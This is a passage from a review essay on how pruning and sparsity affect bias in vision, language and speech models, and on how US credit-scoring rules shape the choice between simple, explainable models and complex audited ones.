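There is much more evidence about *pruning*, which also sets weights to zero, but so that models take less compute to run. Pruned models don't have to be readable, so this is only indirect evidence about interpretability.

In 2020, Hooker and colleagues drew attention to the unequal effects of pruning. They trained several dense and several pruned networks and looked for test cases where the most common prediction among the dense networks differed from that among the pruned ones. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) recounts that certain identity groups were overrepresented among these cases. Accuracy on unusual examples could fall much more than the small changes in overall accuracy suggested.

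In 2022 Tran and colleagues traced such disparities to two properties of a group: the size of its gradient, and how close its members are to the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, summarise that explanation, and a standard approximation shows why both properties matter. If pruning changes the weights by Δ, the loss of a small group s changes by about

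∇L_s · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H_s Δ,

where ∇L_s is the gradient of the group's loss and H_s describes its curvature, or how fast the gradient itself changes. Training ends near a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero. If the group makes up a share g of the data and everyone else is r, then g∇L_s + (1 − g)∇L_r = 0, and therefore

∇L_s = −[(1 − g)/g] ∇L_r.

For a group that makes up 2% of the data, the gradient is 49 times as large as the gradient for the rest of the data and points the opposite way. Pruning could raise the group's loss by 0.49 and lower everyone else's by 0.01 without changing the average loss. Removing different weights could instead lower the group's loss and raise everyone else's.

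The curvature term usually adds to the loss, and it is larger for people near the decision boundary. In a logistic model it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. That product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the term tends to increase the loss more for a group with many uncertain predictions.

The pruning rule can also favour one group directly. *FairGRAPE* (2022) found that some rules for pruning face classifiers kept the weights that mattered most for women, whom the original network already classified more accurately. Accuracy then fell more for men than for women.

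Iofinova and her co-authors ran the best-matched study of pruned networks. They trained image classifiers to predict 40 attributes of the faces in CelebA, gradually removed the smallest weights during training, and used five random seeds. Average accuracy was 90.4% for the dense networks and 91.5% for networks with 99% of their weights removed. To measure stereotyping, they compared predictions with the true labels. If 60% of the people with an attribute are men, but 65% of the people predicted to have it are men, the model amplifies the bias by 5 percentage points.

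Bias amplification hardly changed up to about 90% sparsity, rose slightly between 90% and 95%, and rose more clearly above 95%. The networks above 95% meet the standard for harm, because over several runs they were more stereotyped but at least as accurate as the denser ones. The number of attributes a network predicted also mattered. Dense networks trained to predict a single attribute amplified bias about as much as the 99.5% sparse networks that predicted all 40, and sparsity made little further difference in the single-attribute networks.

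Part of the harm was also easy to repair. Sparser networks didn't predict the rarer value of each attribute often enough, so the researchers adjusted the cut-off for each attribute until the networks predicted that value at the right frequency. This adjustment used no information about identity groups, but it almost eliminated bias amplification at sparsities up to 90% and reduced it at higher ones.

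They also added shortcuts to the training photographs, such as a small yellow square that appeared mostly on smiling faces. Networks at every level of sparsity learned to rely on these shortcuts, and for some attributes the sparser networks relied on them only slightly more.

*Balancing Act* (2023) reports larger losses, but the networks it compares are not equally accurate. It compares a dense network that predicts gender from photographs with versions that have 99% of their weights removed. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.5% for Black faces and from 96.6% to 95.1% for Middle Eastern faces, so the gap between the two groups grew from 6.6 points to 8.6. However, errors rose by a larger proportion for Middle Eastern faces (44%) than for Black faces (35%).

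### Pruned language models

Developers usually prune large language models after training and don't retrain them. The simplest method removes the smallest weights. Another, called Wanda, multiplies each weight's size by the typical strength of the signal it receives and removes the weights with the lowest products.

In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested three pruned chat models on questions that their context doesn't answer. A typical question describes two people and asks which of them did something. The right answer is "unknown", and a model that guesses at random picks the stereotyped answer a third of the time. The table shows results for Wanda. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

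| Model | Perplexity: dense, 50% and 70% sparse | Stereotyped answers: dense, 50% and 70% sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.37, 4.52, 7.12 | 28.2%, 51.9%, 40.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.94, 13.10, 67.71 | 6.5%, 6.5%, 33.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44, 5.66, 19.40 | 14.9%, 14.4%, 38.1% |

Setting half of Mistral's weights to zero raised its perplexity by only 3.5%, so the sparse model is nearly matched with the original. But it gave stereotyped answers nearly twice as often, well above the rate expected from guessing. On questions about race and ethnicity, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 18.1% to 42.7%.

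Rath and Maliakkal conclude that careful pruning is especially dangerous because it preserves fluency while amplifying bias. The two models other than Mistral don't support this at 50% sparsity, since their stereotyping didn't change even though their perplexity rose far more. At 70% sparsity, all three models predicted text much worse, and Gemma gave stereotyped answers at the rate expected from guessing. Rath and Maliakkal report that 47% to 59% of questions previously answered without bias drew at least one stereotyped answer in five tries at this sparsity. But a model that guessed independently each time would produce one on 87% of questions, so lost ability may explain much of this result. The five tries came from the same pruned model, so the study doesn't measure how much the results would vary if developers repeated the training or pruning.

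Pruning sometimes reduces bias. Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, measured bias using two sets of unanswerable questions, UnQover and BBQ, by how often models correctly replied that the answer wasn't stated. When they removed half the weights of Qwen-2.5-7B with a method called SparseGPT, its score on UnQover rose from 73.2% to 78.4%, meaning it was less biased on that test. But its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.7% to 62.2%.

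They also removed a quarter of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. Higher is better in every column.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | UnQover | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 63.2% | 30.1% | 76.4% |
| Smallest weights removed | 62.5% | 17.9% | 69.1% |
| Wanda | 56.5% | 42.0% | 68.2% |
| SparseGPT | 59.1% | 35.6% | 67.1% |
| Debias-SparseGPT | 59.8% | 60.5% | 70.7% |

Pruning with Wanda made the model look less biased on UnQover and more biased on BBQ, although both test whether a model avoids stereotyped answers when a question doesn't give enough information. A study that used only one of them could have found that Wanda reduced bias or increased it, depending on which one it used. Removing the smallest weights lowered the MMLU score by less than a point but made both bias scores worse.

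Debias-SparseGPT, Proskurina and colleagues' own method, adds a penalty to SparseGPT's objective for changes in how the model distinguishes between paired sentences, such as one about women drivers and the same sentence about men. The two versions of SparseGPT produce the same number of zeros, nearly equal MMLU scores and almost identical perplexity (8.17 and 8.19), yet they differ by 25 points on UnQover. Many sparse models are therefore about equally capable, and the rule for removing weights affects how biased the chosen one is. Wanda and both versions of SparseGPT measured the importance of weights on stereotyped sentences, so their scores might differ with ordinary text.

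Proskurina and colleagues suggest that Llama's score changed so much because the dense model already had low confidence in its answers, even the correct ones. Iofinova and colleagues likewise found that most of the predictions that changed under pruning were uncertain. Both fit the explanation based on distance to the decision boundary.

### Pruned speech recognition

Kolluri and colleagues removed whole layers instead of single weights from the speech-recognition model Whisper. They connected its audio encoder to a language model and retrained the link between the two after each cut. Removing two of the 32 layers from the largest encoder lowered the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1%. The rate rose from 27.2% to 28.1% for Black speakers but fell from 21.5% to 19.0% for Native American speakers. Removing eight layers raised the overall rate to 37.6% and widened the gap between Black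 and Asian speakers from 13.5 points to 24.5.

The first cut looks like a hidden harm, since the average improved while the worst-served group lost accuracy. Kolluri and colleagues found in a statistical test that the rise in errors for Black speakers was unlikely to be due to the choice of recordings. But they trained each version from only one seed, so they can't tell whether another training run would give the same result.

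When eight layers are pruned, the gap widens, but accuracy also falls sharply for everyone. Black speakers had 1.99 times the error rate of Asian speakers before pruning and 1.92 times afterwards. On a second collection of English recordings, the error rate for Indian and South Asian accents stayed about 1.4 times the rate for US accents, and the overall error rate rose from the first cut onward. Kolluri and colleagues also cite a study of other speech models in which one form of pruning reduced bias.

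### How far the pruning evidence carries over

Tran's explanation concerns a network that loses weights all at once after training. Gao's models lose theirs during training and keep learning afterwards, so the remaining weights can adapt. This reduces the average loss but doesn't necessarily restore a small group's accuracy. Iofinova's networks also kept learning as they lost weights, which makes them a better guide to Gao's models than Wanda is. Her team got similar results when they pruned an already trained network while continuing to train it, so retraining may matter more than the starting point.

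The results for chat models apply least to Gao's models. Developers train chat models, at a late stage, to indicate when a question has no answer, and pruning can damage that behavior. With 70% of its weights removed, Gemma chose "unknown" for 34% of the questions, down from 93%. Gao's models predict code and never had this training.

Sparsity percentages from pruned networks don't carry over directly to Gao and colleagues' models either. Pruning 99.5% of the weights leaves a network with far fewer working weights than it was designed for. Gao and colleagues set 99.9% of the weights to zero but can widen the network to recover the lost performance. Iofinova's finding that stereotyping grows above 95% sparsity is a reason to test Gao and colleagues' models for bias, but it is not enough to predict the result.

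In *REST*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2023) trained sparse networks from the start, which is closer to Gao's method. Their training images had a planted shortcut, which was the color of a digit, the texture over an object, or a person's gender when the task was to judge age from a face. The table shows accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer helps, averaged over three seeds. In the face task, the shortcut gives the wrong answer on every test image.

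| Images | Training images that break the pattern | Dense | Sparse | Sparse, with rare cases weighted up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.5% | 45.7% | 36.3% | 48.3% |
| Digits | 5% | 93.2% | 89.5% | 93.7% |
| Objects | 0.5% | 25.9% | 23.5% | 26.7% |
| Objects | 5% | 37.0% | 37.4% | 39.4% |
| Faces | 0.5% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 63.5% |

Zhao and colleagues credit sparsity with reducing reliance on shortcuts. With sparsity alone, accuracy was lower on digits, about the same on objects and higher on faces, even though they reported only the best sparsity level they tried. The table has no dense network trained with the weighting, so the gains in the last column may come mostly from the weighting. The results also leave out accuracy on images where the shortcut still works, so the networks may not be equally accurate there. The sparse digit networks kept at most 5% of the weights of an already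 small network and were no wider than the dense one, so they may have been too small for the task. A wider sparse network that matched the dense one's loss might not have the same problem.

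## Credit scoring under a duty to explain decisions

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose to make their models readable. US consumer lenders are under legal pressure to do so, because they must tell rejected applicants the reasons for the refusal.

### Giving reasons for a refusal

Two federal laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, govern how lenders explain credit decisions. A lender that refuses an application, or offers worse terms because of a credit report, must send the applicant an *adverse action notice* with its principal reasons. Blattner and Spiess explain in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) that the notice must state the relevant facts but need not describe the decision rule. Lenders can choose how to identify the reasons, and the regulations discourage listing more than four. The notices help people find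 errors in their credit reports.

An additive model makes the reasons for a refusal easy to find. Suppose a model adds 0.9 to an applicant's log odds of default for a recent missed payment, 0.5 for high card balances and 0.1 for a short credit history. If the applicant is refused, the missed payment and the balances are the main reasons. In a model with interactions between variables, the missed payment might matter only because the balances are high, and there is no single correct way to divide the effect between them. A lender that uses few variables also has fewer relationships to justify.

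US law has not generally required any particular level of transparency, according to Blattner and Spiess. But the developer of a lending model has to show that each relationship in it is a sensible sign of default risk. Uncertainty about compliance has led many lenders to avoid machine learning or restrict it. Some allow only linear effects, while others require each effect to run in one direction, so that an extra missed payment, for example, can never lower the predicted risk.

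Explanation software offers another way to comply. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, worked with Blattner and Spiess to test tools from seven companies and several open-source tools. Some reliably identified the variables behind a refusal. Improving the variables they identified lowered the predicted risk more than improving randomly chosen or closely correlated ones. Other tools did no better than random choice, and the best and worst tools differed most on complex models. A lender with a good tool can find reasons for a complex model's decisions. The tests could not show whether those reasons would make adequate notices, because the data provider had hidden the names of some variables.

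### Less discriminatory alternatives

A neutral-looking rule has a *disparate impact* if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. In the traditional legal challenge to such a rule, as Dai and colleagues describe it, the challenger first shows that a lender approves groups at different rates. The lender can reply that its model is a business necessity, usually because it is as accurate as possible. The challenger can still win by producing a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that serves the business equally well with a smaller gap between groups. A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that such a model exists. Some legal scholars therefore argue that lenders should have to search for one themselves, and some financial institutions already do.

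In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation that implements ECOA, removed much of the legal pressure to search. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page says a final rule of April 22 deleted the "effects test" from the regulation and declared that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule's effective date is July 21, 2026. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years since the law took effect. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether courts will agree.

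The CFPB still lists adverse action notices among the topics the regulation covers, so lenders still have a legal reason to prefer models they can easily explain. But they have less reason to check whether an equally accurate model would treat groups more equally.

### When a regulator should require simple models

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses the choice as a game between a lender and a regulator. The lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator also wants something else, such as a smaller gap between groups. The regulator can't understand a complex model in full and sees only a summary, a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few chosen variables.

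The regulator has two options. It can require a linear model with few variables, which it can control completely. Or it can allow any model and dictate the coefficients in the summary. Under the second option, the lender's best response is

f(x) = x_S β + r(x),

where x_S contains the chosen variables and β the regulator's coefficients. The remainder r(x) is the part of the lender's ideal model that a linear summary can't capture, and the lender is free to keep it.

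Let f_L be the lender's ideal model and f_R the regulator's. Allowing complex models is better for the regulator if

min_β E[(f_L − f_R − x_S β)²] < min_β E[(f_R − x_S β)²].

The left side measures how much of the disagreement the summary misses. The right side measures how far the best simple model falls short of the regulator's ideal. The regulator should therefore require simple models only if the disagreement is harder to summarise than the ideal model. This usually means that the disagreement is very large or that simple models are only slightly less accurate.

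The choice hardly matters if requiring a simple model doesn't reduce accuracy. Suppose the lender's ideal model is linear in the summary's variables. Then the remainder r(x) is zero, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and both options lead to the same model. The argument for allowing complex models therefore depends on their being more accurate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem similarly compares simple rules with more accurate ones.

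If the lender and the regulator instead disagree only about which applicants matter most, Blattner and colleagues show that a fully flexible model suits both, because it makes the best prediction for every kind of applicant. A simple model has to trade accuracy for some applicants against accuracy for others. Suppose a missed payment raises the risk of default by 10 points for 95% of applicants and by 30 points for the rest, and missed payments are equally common in both groups. A model with one effect for everyone will estimate 11 points, which is nearly right for the majority and 19 points too low for the others. The finding about flexible models assumes unlimited data, however, and with limited data they can also be wrong about a small group.

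If the regulator wants a smaller gap between groups, it prefers to adjust the lender's predictions of repayment as follows:

f_R(x) = f_L(x) − λ[g(x) − ḡ] / [2ḡ(1 − ḡ)].

Here g(x) is the majority group's share of people with features x, ḡ is its share of all applicants, and λ is the weight the regulator puts on the gap. When ḡ is 80% and λ is 0.032, predicted repayment rises by 8 points for people whose features occur only in the minority and falls by 2 points for people whose features occur only in the majority.

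The adjustment depends only on how strongly the features indicate group membership, so the most useful summary contains the variables that best predict membership. Blattner and colleagues call this a *targeted* explanation. General-purpose explanation tools instead select the variables that account for most of the model's behaviour, which may not be the ones that cause the gap.

### Simple, complex and audited models

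Blattner and colleagues tested these options on about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models were boosted trees with 518 variables, and the simple ones were linear models with five. An audit fixed the coefficients of five variables in the summary. None of the models used race, but the researchers inferred it from names and addresses to measure the gaps. In the table, a lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85%. The gaps are the majority's figure minus the minority's, in percentage points.

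| Model | Mean squared error | Gap in predicted repayment | Gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 0.093 | 10.1 | 4.5 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.103 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.103 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 0.110 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 0.114 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

Compared with the unaudited complex model, the lender's simple model reduced the approval gap by 2.8 points but had 18% more error. (The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 1.0 point, which doesn't match its table.) The gap in predicted repayment may have narrowed partly because the simple model was less informative, since a model that gave everyone the same score would have no gap.

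Both audited models had less error and a smaller approval gap than either simple model. This is good evidence that audits work better than a five-variable limit, but to set the right coefficients, the regulator in this test had to know its own ideal model, which the researchers computed from the same detailed data that the lender used. A real regulator might know much less. The test also does not show how a simple model as accurate as the boosted trees would treat the two groups.

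In a second test, the researchers measured how the models would perform in a simulated recession. They added 50,000 rejected applicants and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad times. The lender's simple model had more error than its unaudited complex model in both good times (0.104 against 0.093) and bad times (0.196 against 0.178).

The targeted audit lowered the complex model's error in bad times to 0.156 but raised it to 0.125 in good times. Blattner and colleagues conclude that audited complex models are better than simple ones for both sides, but their figures don't fully support this. They assume that the lender gives good times a weight of 80%. Its average error is then 0.131 under the targeted audit and 0.123 with its own simple model, so it would prefer the simple model.

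The FinRegLab study used similar data on people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. A logistic regression with 44 variables had an AUC of 82.0%, and a small neural network with the same variables had 80.2%. Boosted trees with all 652 variables reached 87.1%, and a larger neural network reached 86.0%. Blattner and Spiess report that the complex models generally had smaller disparities as well as better predictions. But in the test by Blattner and colleagues, the unaudited complex model had larger disparities than the simple one. The choice of measure may explain some of this difference, since the ranking of the models in the FinRegLab study depended on the measure of disparity.

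Four of the companies also trained their own models, six in total. One used 20 variables and a method designed for interpretability, and another was a set of boosted trees in which variables' effects could run in only one direction. The report lists the scores under anonymous labels. The lowest AUC was 84.4% and the other five were between 86.3% and 87.1%, so at least one of the two constrained models was within 0.8 points of the best unconstrained trees. Comparing that model's group gaps with those of the unconstrained trees would be close to a matched comparison, but readers can't tell which model is the constrained one.

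### Dropping variables or searching for another model

Lenders have usually tried to reduce disparities by dropping or transforming the variables that contribute most to them. A readable model makes those variables easy to spot. But when Blattner and Spiess dropped the few variables that companies had identified as most important, disparities did not improve significantly and predictions got significantly worse. The remaining variables probably carried much of the same information, as "water" did after people removed "beach" from a concept model.

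Automated searches produced a range of models that reduced disparities with less loss of accuracy. In *joint optimisation*, training minimises both prediction error and the gap between groups. In *adversarial debiasing*, a second model is trained to predict each applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and the first is trained to make this difficult. Blattner and Spiess think these methods worked better because they considered more variables and took fairness into account from the start.

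This is a reason not to rely on reading a model and deleting suspicious variables, but it isn't an argument against readable models, because a lender could also use joint optimisation to train an additive model. The companies also differed on how the law treats information about protected groups during development, which could limit the use of automated searches.

### Who gains from flexible mortgage models

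More flexible models can also widen differences between groups. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) predicted defaults on US mortgages with traditional and machine-learning models. According to *Credit Scores* (2024), replacing logistic regression with a random forest made the predictions more accurate for every group but left Black and white Hispanic borrowers worse off relative to white and Asian borrowers.

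Fuster and colleagues identify two ways this could happen. First, a flexible model can learn relationships that a simple one can't represent. Suppose the true risk of default is 20% for people with low incomes, 6% for middle incomes and 4% for high incomes. If the three groups are equally large and their incomes evenly spaced, a straight line predicts 18%, 10% and 2%. A flexible model corrects all three errors, but it makes credit harder to get for people with low incomes and easier for those in the middle. A racial group with many low-income members would be worse off under the flexible model because the simple one had underestimated those members' risk.

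Second, a flexible model can *triangulate*, inferring race from a combination of permitted variables. It might then give a Black applicant a lower score than a white applicant with the same income and debts, even though the Black applicant is no riskier. This is closer to what the law forbids, and a model with few variables is less able to do it.

Requiring simple models could therefore protect the relative position of Black and Hispanic borrowers, but it would make predictions about them less accurate. Whether this would benefit them depends on which mechanism dominates and whether they can repay the extra loans they receive. Since the random forest was more accurate, the study doesn't show what would happen if the models were equally accurate.

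Other evidence on who benefits from better models is mixed. *Credit Scores* found that its model improved predictions most for people with the lowest credit scores. But it cites Blattner and Nelson, who argue that machine learning does little for marginalised borrowers. In their view, these borrowers' scores are worse mainly because their recorded attributes are distributed differently, which a more sophisticated model doesn't change.

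### How much equally good models differ

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, address the matched case directly. They use the loss of an existing model, such as a bank's current credit score, to set the limit for a Rashomon set, and look for the smallest and largest group gaps in it. To find the smallest, their algorithm works with the sum

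gap(f) + λ[loss(f) − limit].

The algorithm raises λ when a model's loss is over the limit, so that the next round of training puts more weight on accuracy, and lowers it when the loss is under the limit, so that the next round puts more weight on the gap. This produces a mixture of models from different rounds, which the researchers can reduce to at most two models. A lender might then have to choose between two models at random for each applicant, which would be hard to explain in an adverse action notice.

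A further problem is that a bank sees whether applicants default only if it lends to them. Coston and colleagues train a model on the funded loans and use its predictions to fill in the missing outcomes. This works if rejected applicants are as risky as funded applicants with the same recorded features, which won't be true if loan officers turned people down for good reasons that aren't in the data.

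Researchers studied 7,414 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, comparing the predicted risk of people from disadvantaged regions with that of everyone else. Starting from linear models, they found alternatives with a smaller gap between the groups and about the same AUC. The gap looked smaller when they measured it only among people who had received loans than when they included all applicants, so a bank that checks only its own borrowers can underestimate it.

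The lending test was partly a simulation. The bank had funded 44.9% of the applications, and only 2.0% of those loans, about 67, defaulted within five months. The researchers fitted models to the real data and used them to simulate funding decisions and defaults, so they would know every applicant's outcome. The results show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence of how large the gaps are at a real bank.

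Coston and colleagues also compared simple models with the commercial COMPAS score, and every simple model had a smaller racial gap. The simple models were logistic regressions that used only age and the number of prior offences, with a training loss within 1% of the commercial score's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average prediction for Black defendants minus the average for white defendants ranged from −0.060 to 0.120 across these models. For COMPAS, which uses up to 137 features, it was 0.194. Among people who did not reoffend, the gap ranged from 0.044 to 0.117, against 0.174 for COMPAS. The standard errors are too small for chance to be a likely explanation. But the makers of COMPAS developed it on different data, so its larger gap may not be due to its complexity.

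A lender that wants the fairest model in such a range has to search for it. A rough calculation suggests why Dai and colleagues found randomly drawn models so much less fair. Suppose the most accurate model approves people who are more likely than not to repay, and the lender will accept 100 more errors among 10,000 applicants, or 1%. Approving someone with a 40% chance of repaying adds 0.2 expected errors, because the chance of error is 60% if the lender approves them and 40% if it refuses. The lender can therefore approve 500 such people. If they all belong to a minority group of 2,000 applicants, the group's approval rate rises by 25 points. A random model spreads its changes over all applicants, so their effects on the gap in approval rates largely cancel out. The calculation treats wrong approvals and wrong refusals as equally costly, which most lenders would not.

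Dai and colleagues developed efficient ways to find the fairest model under certain conditions, for two measures of fairness, one based on approval rates and the other on error rates. They also cite Laufer and colleagues' proof that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly. Laufer and colleagues also warn that a model that looks fairer during the search may not be fairer for new applicants.

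The Rashomon set grows very quickly with the tolerance, so Dai and colleagues advise companies to search with the largest loss of accuracy they can accept. A simple model class can make that search more manageable. There are algorithms for sparse trees, and a method by Gillis and colleagues searches linear models for the least discriminatory one.
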